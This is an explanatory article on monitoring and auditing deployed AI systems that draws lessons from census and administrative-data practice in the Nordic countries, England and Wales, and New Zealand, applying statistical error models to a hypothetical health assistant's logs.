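# Continuous monitoring and periodic audits of deployed AI systems: what official statistics can teach

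## What is the difference between monitoring an AI system and auditing it?

To learn how an AI system behaves in use, its operator can monitor it continuously, through the records that everyday use leaves behind, or examine it at intervals, with a test or an audit. Monitoring gives quick results about a very large number of real cases, but nobody looks closely at most of them. An examination takes longer and covers far fewer cases, but the examiner can choose them and study each one in full.

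National statistical agencies also face this choice. A census is thorough, expensive and rare, and since the 1970s a number of governments have tried to replace it with records that tax offices and health services already keep. Some people were missing from the records, definitions changed, and there was no independent, accurate count to check the totals against. Operators of AI systems now face the same problems, which the agencies have worked on for much longer.

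Suppose a health service runs an AI assistant that advises the public about symptoms, medicines and when to see a doctor. It handles 1,000,000 conversations a month, and the operator wants to know what share of them contain unsafe advice. The service logs the text of each conversation, the time and the model version. Nobody marks a conversation as safe or unsafe when it ends, and the log does not record what the person did next.

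### Four ways to check a system in use

Continuous monitoring is ongoing measurement of a deployed system using the records its normal use produces. At the health service, software would go through each day's conversations and count the worrying ones. Doctors cannot read a million conversations a month, so a judge model, an AI model or classifier that labels records automatically, would process most of them.

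A point-in-time evaluation tests a system on one date, using cases the tester chose. Doctors might write a few hundred questions about chest pain or drug interactions, agree on the right answers, and put the questions to the assistant. They then know what a correct reply looks like, which the log doesn't show, but not whether real patients ask similar questions.

A periodic audit is an examination of a system and the claims made about it, carried out at set intervals and usually by someone independent of the operator. If the health service publishes a figure for unsafe advice, an auditor checks whether the figure can be trusted. An event-triggered review is an extra examination prompted by a specific event, such as the release of a new model version or harm to a patient.

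| | Who usually does it | On which cases | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | The operator, who holds the logs | Whatever users bring | For as long as the system runs |
| Point-in-time evaluation | The developer or an outside testing group | Cases the tester chose | On one date, often before release |
| Periodic audit | Someone independent of the operator | Claims about the system, with real cases, documents and interviews as evidence | At set intervals |
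| Event-triggered review | The operator or an auditor | The part of the system that the event affects | Whenever such an event occurs |

Monitoring and auditing depend on each other. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define an audit of a leading AI developer as rigorous verification of its safety and security claims by a third party with access to non-public information. They warn that a conclusion that was accurate at the time of the audit may mislead within days or weeks, because the model, the software around it and the users all change. So they want periodic audits for matters that change slowly, such as governance, reviews after major changes, and automated monitoring for whatever changes fastest. Auditors would state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse when those assumptions stopped holding. One job of monitoring would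 then be to detect when an audit has expired.

Monitoring also depends on audits. According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an audit should state what the operator monitors, how often, and what change should lead to a reassessment. The auditor should also check that the logs contain enough information to investigate a failure, including inputs, outputs, model versions and settings.

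Writers use the two terms inconsistently. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a "continuous audit", in which software assesses risks and controls all the time instead of on scheduled dates. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) counts periodic and event-triggered checks as forms of monitoring, and recommends that operators choose among them according to risk. Where the cases come from and who is responsible for the conclusion are therefore better ways to tell an audit from monitoring than frequency is. A yearly review of the logs by the operator's own staff is still monitoring, but an hourly automated check can be part of an audit if someone independent of the operator designed it and reports on it.

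An audit also needs a stated claim or standard to test the system against. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that the tool met a different test of fairness, calibration, which requires a given score to mean the same risk in each group. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which standard the tool had to meet.

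### What practitioners told NIST

The fullest account of how unsettled the field is comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which NIST numbers AI 800-4, drew on three online workshops in April and May 2025. One brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies, another 26 outside experts, and the largest 157 people from NIST's AI Consortium, among them academics, companies that deploy AI and third-party evaluators. The team also reviewed 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted what people had said into themes and arrived at six categories of monitoring:

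- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operational: does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is the system transparent to the people who use it, and are its outputs good?
- Security: can someone attack or misuse it?
- Compliance: does it follow the laws and rules that apply to it?
- Large-scale impacts: does its wide use help people to flourish?

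Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. The health service's question about unsafe advice, for example, could belong under functionality or human factors. Vadlamani and colleagues use the same six categories, slightly renamed, as types of audit.

Rao and colleagues also list questions that practitioners could not answer. One participant asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?" They do not answer it, and their definition of monitoring covers any type of measurement, including evaluation, so it includes most audits. They draw on organisers' notes and excerpts from papers, which are good evidence of what specialists find confusing or difficult but cannot show how common each difficulty is.

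Monitoring described as continuous usually combines activities that run at different intervals. The health service might store conversations as they happen, run the judge model overnight, and have a doctor read a handful of flagged cases each month. Only the storage is strictly continuous. A fault that the judge model misses could stay in the log for weeks before the doctor finds it, if the doctor ever does. The mean time to detection, which is the average delay between the start of a problem and its discovery, is therefore more informative than the word "continuous". *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* recommends keeping this delay short.

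Many of the complaints stem from the lack of a correct answer to compare the system's output with. Rao and colleagues found, in both the workshops and the literature, that correct labels for live cases are often late, expensive or never available. The health service has the same problem, because it has the conversations but no correct labels for them.

### Censuses, surveys and records

The census is the most complete of the four main ways statisticians learn about a population. The fourth revision of the United Nations' *Principles and Recommendations for Population and Housing Censuses* (2025) requires a census to record each individual separately, cover everyone in a defined territory, refer to one point in time, recur at regular intervals, and yield figures for small areas. It recommends holding one at least every ten years. In a traditional census, every household fills in a questionnaire.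 This takes a large temporary workforce, and the results can arrive long after the count.

In a sample survey, statisticians question a small part of the population and infer the rest from the answers. They pick people by chance, and the inference is sound because they know each person's probability of selection. To draw the sample, they need a list of people or addresses, which in many countries comes from the last census.

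Administrative data are records, such as tax or health records, that an organisation keeps to run a service and that are later reused for statistics. A population register is a list of a country's residents that officials continuously update for births, deaths, arrivals and departures. *Guidelines on the use of registers and administrative data* (2018), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), defines a register as a systematic collection of data on individual units, organised to allow updating. In 1981, Denmark conducted the first census based wholly on registers, without a questionnaire.

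Most of this carries over to the health assistant. In a census, doctors would read every conversation. A survey would be an audit sample, meaning a random sample of real cases that qualified people examine in full. The log corresponds to administrative data.

### Why a very large record can still be wrong

A survey can be wrong because of chance in who was picked. Statisticians call this sampling error. It shrinks as the sample grows, and quadrupling the number of responses halves it. Bias is error in the same direction each time, which happens because some kinds of cases are more likely to get into the data or because the measurement is off. Collecting more data in the same way does not remove bias.

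The statistician Xiao-Li Meng compares sampling to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred well, one spoonful is enough, whatever the size of the pot. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for what happens when nobody has stirred. The gap between the average in the data and the average in the whole population is

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

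Here *f* is the fraction of the population in the data, σ (the standard deviation) is how much the quantity varies from case to case, and ρ is the correlation between a case's value and whether it got into the data. Random selection keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Without random selection, even a small ρ can cause a large error.

Meng's example is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey of voters, people who intended to vote for Donald Trump were very slightly less likely to respond and say so, with ρ at about −0.005. Meng calculated the effect on a dataset covering 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With *f* at 0.01, the middle term is close to 10, and for a nearly even race σ is about 0.5. Multiplying the three gives an estimate of Trump's support that is about 2.5 percentage points too low. The usual margin of error for 2.3 million random responses would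 be less than a tenth of a point, so the estimate would look much more accurate than it was. A random sample of about 400 people would have been as accurate.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) examined two surveys conducted during the pandemic, one with about 250,000 responses a week and another with about 75,000. Both put first-dose vaccination well above the official count, with margins of error far too small to cover the gap, while a much smaller traditional poll came closer. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two Indian surveys, one with a median of 25,000 responses and a carefully designed one with 2,700. The large survey erred by 37% on average and the small one by 14%, so careful design helped considerably but did not make the small survey accurate.

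Operators of one of the American surveys replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021). They agreed that size alone does not make a survey accurate, but objected that Meng's measure leaves out every survey error other than bias in who responds, and that no single number can show whether a survey suits a purpose. The first objection also applies to AI logs. If a log holds every conversation, *f* equals 1, the middle term is zero and no selection error remains. But the formula assumes that the recorded values are correct, and a judge model that misreads conversations will get the share of unsafe advice wrong even if it reads all million of them.

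### Records made for another purpose

In both countries, the official vaccination count that revealed the surveys' errors came from administrative records. Such records can be excellent, but that depends on how well their original purpose fits the new question.

*Statistical challenges of administrative and transaction data* (Hand, 2018) describes such data as "data exhaust", left over after an organisation has used them to run itself. They look cheap, complete and up to date, and they show what people did, which may differ from what they say they did. Hand finds exceptions to each of these advantages. A bank has repayment records for all its borrowers, but it lent only to people it already thought were good risks, so the records are a misleading guide to new applicants. In England and Wales, police records of crime and the national crime survey have sometimes moved in opposite directions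 because they define crime differently.

The operator of an AI system likewise keeps logs to run the service and trace faults. The logs are plentiful, arrive within seconds and record real use, but nobody designed them to measure how often the system's advice is unsafe. Adding a feedback button only partly helps. One participant in the NIST workshops expected most users to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy ones to answer. If only unhappy users answer, whether people respond is correlated with what they would say, and Meng's ρ measures that correlation.

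Vaccination records count vaccinations well because recording the injection is part of the job of giving it. The assistant's log should count conversations well for much the same reason. But the assistant can give unsafe advice without disrupting the service, and no step requires anyone to notice. The log contains the text a doctor would need to judge the advice, but it doesn't record whether the advice was safe.

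## What happened when countries tried to replace the census with administrative records?

A government that wants to drop the census must first find out whether its administrative records can replace it. The Nordic countries' records could, after long preparation. England and Wales worked towards the same goal for about ten years, then chose in June 2025 to hold another census. New Zealand announced that month that it would end its census, but the bill needed to do so stalled in August 2026.

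### The Nordic countries

According to Zhang's *Topics of statistical theory for register-based statistics*, Nordic agencies set up their first statistical registers in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Denmark held a register-based census in 1981, but the Nordic countries did not all take their censuses from registers alone until 2011. The change spares residents from filling in forms and saves money in the long run. It also lets statisticians follow the same people over many years and publish figures for small areas.

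Much of this depends on the personal identity number, which every resident has and which appears in the files of the tax office, the health service and the employer. Zhang gives the example of a statistician who starts from a register of exam results to find the highest level of education each person has reached. Somebody who passed five exams has five entries in that register, and somebody who never sat one has none. The statistician therefore has to group the results by person and then link them to the population register, which lists everybody. If the registers share a number, a computer only has to match digits. Otherwise it has to compare names, birth dates and addresses, and may mistake a woman who has married, moved and changed her name for two people, or two men with the same name and birth date for one.

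The number would be of little use if the population register were out of date. Nordic residents are legally required to report a change of address, and they need to be registered to use many public services, so most have good reason to keep their entries correct.

Other European countries, including the Netherlands, combine registers with sample surveys that cover what the registers lack. Statisticians call this a virtual census.

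Even the Nordic countries switched to administrative records without a full account of how accurate the new figures were. Zhang, who worked at Statistics Norway, wrote in 2011 that register statistics still lacked a theory of their errors. Unlike survey statisticians, register statisticians mostly could not put a margin of error on their results. Zhang compared register statistics to survey sampling before 1934, when the statistician Jerzy Neyman gave it a mathematical basis.

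### England and Wales

England and Wales have no population register, and the tax office and the health service identify people by different numbers. In 2014 the National Statistician recommended a mainly online census for 2021, with more use of administrative data, and the government said its ambition was to use other sources after that.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the census, spent the next decade researching what linked records could show. Between June and October 2023, it consulted the public on a new system. Stats NZ's *MM2863 Next Census Cabinet and Legislative approach* (2025), a briefing from New Zealand's statistical agency that reviews other countries' plans, quotes the proposal to "primarily use administrative data such as tax or benefit data", supported by surveys and other sources.

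The decision on what to recommend lay with the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees the ONS. It had set three conditions for any new system:

- Users had to agree that it met their core needs for figures on the population and housing.
- It had to be flexible enough to cope with new needs and with changes in its data sources.
- Its methods had to pass peer review and meet legal and ethical requirements, the public had to accept the plans, and there had to be a business case.

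Users still had doubts, mainly about detail. They told the Authority that they needed very fine-grained statistics, which a questionnaire to the whole population could provide. The Authority also acknowledged that the ONS was struggling to get data from other parts of government. The traditional census, by contrast, had just worked well. In 2021, 97% of households filled it in, and the response rate was at least 88% in every local authority.

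In June 2025 the UK Statistics Authority recommended a compulsory questionnaire census for 2031, and the government accepted. The Authority still wanted work on administrative data to continue, and thought such data might one day be more useful than a traditional census. It argued for the 2031 census partly on the grounds that it would improve the administrative statistics.

The ONS estimates the population between censuses by starting from the last census count, adding births and arrivals, and subtracting deaths and departures. Errors, especially about migration, build up until the next census provides a new starting point. They also affect other statistics, because statisticians use the population estimates to weight surveys and to turn counts of deaths or crimes into rates. A census therefore serves as a reference measurement, meaning a better but less frequent measurement used to check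 and correct a continuous one.

The census would also make administrative data more useful. The ONS plans to put particular effort into reaching groups that records and surveys tend to miss. Their census answers would help it identify who is missing from the records and where the records are wrong, and adjust for both in later years. The records would in turn support the census collection and supply information on topics such as income. They would also give some protection if fewer people respond in 2031, a risk the Authority took seriously because response to social surveys, and to recent censuses abroad, had been low.

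This choice means the country will pay for a full census and for the development of an administrative system at the same time. Detailed census results are also slow to appear. The first figures from 2021 came out a year after the collection, and the last major release did not come until the end of 2023. Public hostility to data sharing does not seem to have forced the decision, since the ONS had found people broadly willing to accept such sharing throughout the previous decade.

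### New Zealand's decision to end the census

New Zealand holds a census every five years. *Census scrapped as Stats NZ eyes cheaper data future* (McGregor, 2025) reports that the response rate fell from 95.1% in 2006 to 88.3% in 2023. The 2018 census, the first that people completed mainly online, went even worse. Stats NZ published the first results late and used administrative records to add people who had not responded. According to Stats NZ's *Regulatory Impact Statement* on the options for reform, the records brought the head count close to complete but could not fill the gaps in data on iwi (tribal) affiliation, household structure, housing quality or disability.

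Costs went up at the same time. Shane Reti, then the statistics minister, said the census had cost NZ$104 million in 2013 and NZ$325 million in 2023, and that the next would cost about NZ$400 million over five years, interest.co.nz reported. For its household surveys, Stats NZ now visits a home up to ten times to get an answer, compared with up to three around 2006. Events can also disrupt a count that takes place within a few weeks. An earthquake delayed the 2011 census, and a cyclone added NZ$36 million to the cost of the 2023 one.

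Stats NZ compared three options. The first was to repeat the 2023 method in 2028, but it had NZ$100 million less to spend than for the previous census. The second was a cheaper full census with little follow-up of people who didn't respond. Stats NZ expected 75 to 80% of the population to respond to this, and if the overall rate was 75%, only about 55 to 60% of Māori and Pacific people. The third, which it preferred, was to take most of the information from administrative records, starting in 2030, and survey up to 5% of the population each year to check the records and fill the gaps.

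The cheap census was likely to do badly, which is a serious argument for New Zealand's choice. A census is a useful check on other data only if it is more accurate than they are, and a census that two in five Māori and Pacific people ignore may not be. Since 2021 Stats NZ has published an experimental census made from records alone, and it judges the records at least as good as the census for about half of the variables, including age, birthplace and location. Yearly figures would also suit councils and businesses, which had asked for more up-to-date data. Christchurch City Council (2026), a large user of census data, accepted the need for the change.

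A panel of ten experts, whom Stats NZ had asked for advice, recommended a slower transition in August 2024, with one last full census in 2028 and a new approach, built around a continuous survey, from 2033. They doubted that the government's data systems would be ready sooner. Stats NZ replied that it could not afford any of the five options the panel had considered. It also cited an independent review of the 2023 census, which found that planning a traditional census and a new model at the same time would be extremely difficult and expensive. In its *Response to the Future Census Independent Evaluation Panel report*, Stats NZ accepted 34 of the panel's 83 recommendations, but not the final census. The officials who checked the quality of the impact statement found it hard to tell how different the second and third options were without figures for costs, risks and benefits.

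### The objections, and the bill

Reti announced the decision in June 2025. Demographers told RNZ (2025), the public broadcaster, that it might be irreversible and might worsen the undercounting of Māori and Pacific people. Len Cook, who had run the statistical agencies of both New Zealand and the United Kingdom, argued that people would trust a replacement only if it was transparent, validated and independently peer-reviewed.

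Other objections concerned what the records contain. In *NZDep Submission on Census amendment bill*, Crampton (2026) spoke for the researchers who produce the country's deprivation index. Officials collect administrative data from individuals, but much of the index concerns households and dwellings. The researchers expected that records would never show whether a home is damp or mouldy, and probably never show whether its occupants have internet access. The planned annual survey could cover both, but a sample gives much less detail about small areas than a full count.

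The New Zealand government introduced the *Data and Statistics (Census) Amendment Bill* (New Zealand Parliament, 2026) in March 2026. Under the bill, Stats NZ would publish census statistics every year from the financial year 2030/31, and the penalties specific to the five-yearly census would be repealed. The parliamentary committee that examined the bill received 177 submissions, many asking for an independent review before the change went ahead. Stats NZ offered a panel of outside experts to assess the quality of the records and the readiness of the methods, but the panel would have no power to reopen the decision.

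A majority of the committee recommended the bill, but the Labour and Green members dissented. Labour accepted the idea of modernising the census but wanted an independent review and independently checked costs first. It pointed out that officials expected accuracy and coverage to fall in the early years. The Greens asked for one more full census in 2028 to test the administrative records against.

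Labour's opposition mattered because the census is tied to elections. Under current law, each census leads to a redrawing of electoral boundaries, so an annual census would mean new boundaries every year. A companion bill would separate the two, but the New Zealand Law Society (2026) noted that the bill would amend entrenched provisions, which Parliament can change only with the votes of three-quarters of its members or with voters' approval in a referendum. Stats NZ had already advised the minister, in *MM3003 Proposals for amending the Data and Statistics Act*, that the reform could need a 75% vote and that a 2028 census might be necessary if the law did not change in 2026.

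In August 2026 Labour withdrew its support, and the minister said the bill would have to wait for the next parliamentary term (interest.co.nz, *Government census changes on hold after Labour pulls support*, 2026). At the end of October the New Zealand Parliament still listed the bill at its second reading, so it has not become law.

The election of 7 November did not make the reform easier. The governing coalition lost its majority, according to Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026). Labour won 36 of the 130 seats, according to News Wire's *Final New Zealand election count leaves the coalition one seat short* (2026). The companion bill's three-quarters threshold is 98 votes, and all the other parties together have 94, so the bill cannot reach it without Labour. On 30 November a caretaker government was still in office, and Oliver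 (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government was unlikely before the new year. There has been no decision on the census since the election.

The law therefore still requires a census in 2028, but it is less clear whether Stats NZ can hold one. Farrar's *We may have a census after all* (2026) noted a report in *The Post*, a Wellington newspaper, that the agency had said it would be too late to hold one in the normal way. Interest.co.nz's *Despite funding concerns, Statistics NZ is expected to carry out a 2028* (2026) reported that a former Government Statistician thought it was possible with brutal cost control. New Zealand may end up with the final census that its expert panel recommended, but with less time to prepare it. Work on the administrative records is going ahead in any case. New Zealand Government's *Cross-government plan to deliver stronger data* (2026) announced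 a three-year programme, begun in August, to make them more complete, accurate and timely.

### Which conditions made the difference

| | Nordic countries | England and Wales | New Zealand |
|---|---|---|---|
| One identity number across government records | Yes | No | No |
| Legal duty to register one's address | Yes | No | No |
| Preparation | More than ten years in Denmark, longer elsewhere | Since 2014, and still going on | Since 2012, with no full census planned beside the new system |
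| Choice | Registers only | A census in 2031, with more use of records | Records first from 2030, but the law has not passed |

Three cases can't prove which condition mattered most. The identity number and the duty to register clearly set the Nordic countries apart, and critics in New Zealand made this point. The Greens noted that Israel, Sweden and the Netherlands all have compulsory registration. The expert comments in Science Media Centre's *Nationwide census scrapped* include the view that the Dutch system is a poor guide for New Zealand, because it relies on municipal records and on a public that understands how the government uses them.

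Stats NZ links records without a common number, but it makes more linkage errors as a result. The health service with the AI assistant would face the same difficulty if it wanted to know what happened to its users. It could look up who went to hospital in the days after asking about chest pain if each conversation carried the patient's health number, but not if people used the assistant anonymously.

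Money and response rates probably better explain why England and Wales kept the census while New Zealand tried to drop it. Identifiers do not explain the difference, since neither has a population register. The ONS had a recent census with a very high response rate and a government willing to pay for another, while Stats NZ had a weaker census and a smaller budget. Farrar, a New Zealand blogger, drew the opposite conclusion from the same troubles and said the answer was to improve Stats NZ. Australia's experience gives him some support, since it suggests that a high response rate is still possible in a broadly similar country. Its 2026 census was on track for a response rate above 95%, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Australians come together to complete the 2026 Census* (2026).

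Trust also mattered, though privacy was less of an issue than one might expect. When Stats NZ consulted the public in 2024, half of those who responded supported a change and another 15% were neutral, though some of the rest worried about privacy and security. But the agency failed to convince experts and opposition MPs that the new figures would be accurate, and the three-quarters rule allowed those MPs to block the change.

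More overlap between the census and its replacement might have answered some of those doubts. Stats NZ had compared its records with the 2018 and 2023 censuses, but its proposed system also included a new annual survey, due to start in 2027. A full census in 2028 would have let it test the records and the survey together against a count of the same population. When RNZ broadcast *StatsNZ defends decision not to have final census in 2028* (2025), the agency was still resisting a 2028 census, and cost was a real obstacle.

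An AI operator can take the same precaution far more cheaply. If the health service wants a judge model to replace the doctors who read a random sample of conversations, it can keep the doctors on for a few months and have both assess the same conversations. If it ends the doctors' reviews without this overlap and the measured rate of unsafe advice then jumps, it will have no recent assessments by doctors that it could use to work out whether the assistant has got worse or the judge model is wrong.

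## How do statistical agencies assess the quality of records they did not design?

A statistical agency that uses a tax file or a job register did not decide what went into it. To assess the file's quality, the agency can trace how the records came about, from what their owner wanted to know to what ended up in the file, and look for errors at every step. It cannot calculate a margin of error for the file as it would for a survey.

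Stats NZ and UNECE both draw on a model by Zhang, who extended a scheme that survey researchers already used. The model has two phases because the records serve two purposes. In phase one, statisticians judge how well each source serves its owner. In phase two, they judge how well it serves the statistic they want to produce, usually after combining it with other sources. For example, a register may be good enough for paying benefits but poor at showing how many people have jobs.

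Both phases cover representation (which cases are in the data) and measurement (what the data contain on each case).

### Phase one: a single source

Zhang's main example is a job register that a government keeps to administer sick pay and child-care benefits. Employers report to it when they hire or dismiss someone, or when an employee goes on leave.

Ideally the register would include every job substantial enough to qualify for benefits, but to keep reporting manageable, employers might only have to report jobs that last more than two weeks and take at least 20 hours a week. Someone who works seven eight-hour days in less than two weeks puts in 56 hours, compared with 40 hours over two weeks for someone working 20 hours a week, but the shorter job never reaches the register. Zhang uses the term "frame error" for the difference between the cases that ought to be in the data and those that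 could get there.

Employers also fail to report some events that they should, and some misunderstand the rules and report events that don't belong. These are selection errors. The register's owner then checks the entries, and may reject a valid one because a detail is missing or leave a duplicate in place. Zhang calls this missing or redundancy error.

The measurement line starts with the information somebody wants about each case. Validity error is the gap between that information and what people actually record. A survey on political orientation, for instance, might ask which party someone voted for at the last election. Administrative registers have less validity error in phase one, because officials mostly need concrete facts such as dates and social security numbers. Measurement error occurs when the recorded value is wrong, and processing error occurs when somebody trying to correct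 the data later changes a value that was right.

These errors take some practice to tell apart. Stats NZ's *Guide to reporting on administrative data quality* (2016), which turns Zhang's model into instructions for the agency's staff, uses the example of a retail chain whose system can record only card payments. Cash sales can never enter the database, so their absence is a frame error. If a store manager forgets to run the reporting tool for a week, the missing sales are a selection error. If a fault holds up a week of sales and the system then dates them all to the day of the repair, that is a measurement error. All three would make the week's sales look low, but the chain would need to fix the first by replacing the system, the second by reminding the manager, and the third only by correcting the dates.

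### Phase two: from events to people

The agency wants to count employed people, but the entries in the job register are events. Zhang calls the entries in a source "objects" and the things a statistic counts "units". The agency has to regroup the objects into units before it can count them.

Errors can change type when an agency sorts records of events by person and links them to the population register. Suppose the agency classifies people as employed if its records show that someone hired them and show no dismissal. An employer dismisses a woman and fails to report it. In phase one this is a selection error, because an event is missing. After the sorting and linking, the file includes everyone but gives the woman the wrong employment status. A check for missing people would not detect the error.

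Phase two has three errors of its own on the representation side. Coverage error is the difference between the people the agency has linked and the target population. Stats NZ gives the hypothetical example of linking tax records to university enrolments to study qualifications and income. A misspelt name can prevent a record from being linked, people who studied abroad have a degree but no enrolment record, and people who have since emigrated may still appear in both files.

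Identification error is a mistake in deciding which linked records belong together. Zhang gives the example of an adult son who lives with his partner, away from his parents. Family records group him with his parents, but housing records group him with his partner. Unit error can arise when an agency has to create the units it wants to count. Most European countries have no complete list of households, so statisticians construct households from data on people, families and dwellings. Mistakes in this step also affect figures on household income and poverty. Zhang proposes establishing the true households in an audit sample, comparing them with the register, and working out how uncertain the resulting statistics are.

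On the measurement side, relevance error is the gap between what the agency wants to know and the definition it uses. Mapping error occurs when the agency translates the source's values into that definition. For example, the job title "senior researcher" could belong to a professor at one institute and an assistant professor at another. Sources may also conflict, and the agency may resolve the conflict wrongly. Zhang calls this compatibility error and points out that sources can disagree even if nobody has made a mistake. For instance, someone who loses a job may claim benefits at once, before the employer has to report the dismissal.

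### Stats NZ's indicators and its third phase

The model helps statisticians find errors but does not measure them. Stats NZ's *Quality indicators for phase 1 errors* lists 25 indicators for measuring them, most with a formula, grouped under the six phase-one errors. They include the share of records that fail a test of logic, such as a record of a married ten-year-old, the share of duplicates, and the delay before a change in the population reaches the file. Staff don't have to calculate all 25. They first work out which errors matter most in a dataset and then choose indicators for those.

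Stats NZ also rates each error on its tendency to cause bias and variance (random scatter). It rates validity and frame errors as high for bias and low for variance. These errors deserve the most attention in a very large file, where bias matters more than variance.

Undercoverage and overcoverage need separate indicators because they can cancel out in the total. Suppose an agency uses a list of taxpayers to count a country's one million permanent residents. If 100,000 residents pay no tax and 100,000 taxpayers live abroad, the list has the right number of names, but a tenth of them are wrong. Undercoverage is the number of missing people divided by the size of the target population. The agency can't get either number from the list, so it needs a census or another good list, or has to estimate how many people are missing.

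An agency can introduce new errors when it turns a clean, linked file into a published statistic, for example by adjusting totals for people it knows the records miss. Reid, Zabala and Holmberg (2017), in *Extending TSE to Administrative Data*, therefore added a third phase at Stats NZ, which covers estimation and the final output. TSE stands for total survey error, the tradition Zhang's model comes from. Rocci, Varriale and Luzi (2022) reworked the earlier phases, describing in more detail how sources are combined, so that an agency can use the model to design and monitor the process as well as judge the result.

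### Checking records before and after they arrive

Zhang's model sorts errors by cause, but an agency also needs to know when to look for them. UNECE's *Guidelines for Assessing the Quality of Administrative Sources for Use in Censuses* (2021) arrange the checks by stage of production. Many countries could use these guidelines. Of 52 countries with information on their plans for the 2020 census round, 13 planned to rely on registers, 16 planned to combine registers with other data collection, and 23 planned a traditional census.

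In the source stage, before the agency has any data, staff study the documentation and talk to the supplier about definitions, delays, legal access and whether the supplier can deliver reliably. In the data stage, they check the delivered file against what they were led to expect. The process stage covers the agency's own work, such as linking records, resolving conflicts and filling gaps. In the output stage, the agency assesses the census figures and may return to an earlier stage because of what it finds.

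*Assessing the Quality of Administrative Data in a Census* (Schumacher, 2022), a US Census Bureau note based on the guidelines, stresses that the source stage applies to every new delivery, not only the first, because the supplier may have changed a definition or a collection method. It also gives an example of the process stage improving data. Ecuador's statistical office linked an employment survey to the civil registry, and the quality of identification in the survey rose from 71% to 83%.

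An AI operator can easily skip the source stage, because the logs are already on its servers. But the engineers who set up the logging are suppliers in UNECE's sense, and the people who calculate the rate of unsafe advice may never have asked them what is not logged. The United Nations' *Module for Quality Assurance when using Administrative and Other Data Sources* (2025) covers data of this kind, which private companies collect in their regular operations. It has ten critical requirements for agencies that use data they did not design, and it recommends a written agreement with the data provider, which may commit both sides to monitoring quality jointly.

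### Accuracy is only one part of quality

The United Nations and European frameworks also describe what makes a published statistic good. The UN's has 19 principles and the European code of practice 16, and both deal with the institution and its methods as well as its figures. For the figures, the UN Statistics Division's *Handbook on Management and Organization of National Statistical Systems* gives these dimensions:

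- Relevance: the statistics meet the needs of the people who use them.
- Accuracy and reliability: they are close to the true values.
- Timeliness and punctuality: they appear soon after the period they describe, and on the promised date.
- Accessibility and clarity: people can find and understand them.
- Coherence and comparability: users can combine them with related figures and compare them over time and between places.

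Applying these dimensions to the health service would reveal a weakness that checking accuracy alone would miss. Doctors might measure unsafe advice accurately in both January and June, but if they used a stricter standard in June, the two figures would not be comparable.

### When an algorithm does the classifying

Agencies increasingly use machine learning to produce statistics. UNECE's *Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2022) covers projects in which algorithms assign codes to text, correct data and fill in missing values, or interpret imagery. These algorithms produce intermediate results, such as an occupation code for each person, but older quality frameworks mostly deal with final statistics. Yung, Tam and colleagues (2022) therefore wrote a quality framework for statistical algorithms, which they want agencies to use alongside the older ones. *Quality Dimensions of Machine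 Learning in Official Statistics* (Dumpert, 2024) lists its five dimensions as accuracy, explainability, reproducibility, timeliness and cost-effectiveness.

A judge model is an algorithm of this sort, since its labels are an intermediate step towards the rate of unsafe advice. The other dimensions matter as well as accuracy. If the judge model labels the same conversation differently when run again, part of any movement in the monthly rate may be noise. If nobody can tell why it labelled a conversation unsafe, doctors will struggle to correct a systematic mistake. If it costs so much that the operator can run it on only a tenth of conversations, the operator has to choose that tenth at random.

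*Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (Schenk and Kern, 2024) points out that agencies had not explicitly discussed fairness as an aspect of quality, and explains how it relates to the five dimensions. This matters for the health service because a judge model that handles fluent English well but broken English badly could be accurate on average and still miss most of the unsafe advice that recent immigrants receive.

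Stats NZ's guide counts errors from statistical models as mapping errors, so such a model can fit into Zhang's scheme. The guide recommends asking which units a model performs poorly for, how stable it is over time and how uncertain its estimates are. An operator could ask the same questions about its judge model.

### The same errors in the assistant's logs

The health service's logs can contain all twelve errors. In phase one, the standard is the engineers' purpose in keeping the logs, which is to run the service and trace faults. In phase two, it is the figure the operator wants to publish on unsafe advice to patients.

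| Error | In official statistics | In the assistant's logs | Possible indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one: frame | Employers need not report short jobs | Some patients reach the assistant through a partner's app that sends no logs | Share of use that comes through such apps |
| Phase one: selection | An employer forgets to report a dismissal | Logging fails for an hour while the assistant keeps running | Share of requests to the server with no log entry |
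| Phase one: missing or redundancy | The register's owner keeps a duplicate entry | The app resends a message and the log keeps both copies | Share of entries with a repeated message number |
| Phase one: validity | A person's last vote stands in for political orientation | An error code stands in for a failed reply, although a garbled reply may not trigger one | Share of faults reported by users that have no error code |
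| Phase one: measurement | A builder writes $20,000 instead of $200,000 on a form | The log gives the wrong model version for a reply | Share of entries that conflict with the release records |
| Phase one: processing | Staff "correct" a figure that was right | Software that removes personal details also deletes the name of a drug | Share of edited messages in a checked sample that lost medical details |
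| Phase two: coverage | Emigrants stay in the linked file and people with misspelt names drop out | Staff tests count as use, and conversations without a health number drop out when the operator links them to hospital records | Share of conversations that the operator cannot link |
| Phase two: identification | Two files give different addresses for one person | A mother and son share an account, and the operator takes them for one patient | Share of accounts with conflicting ages |
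| Phase two: unit | Statisticians group people into the wrong households | Software groups conversations into the wrong episodes of illness | Share of episodes that a doctor would split or merge |
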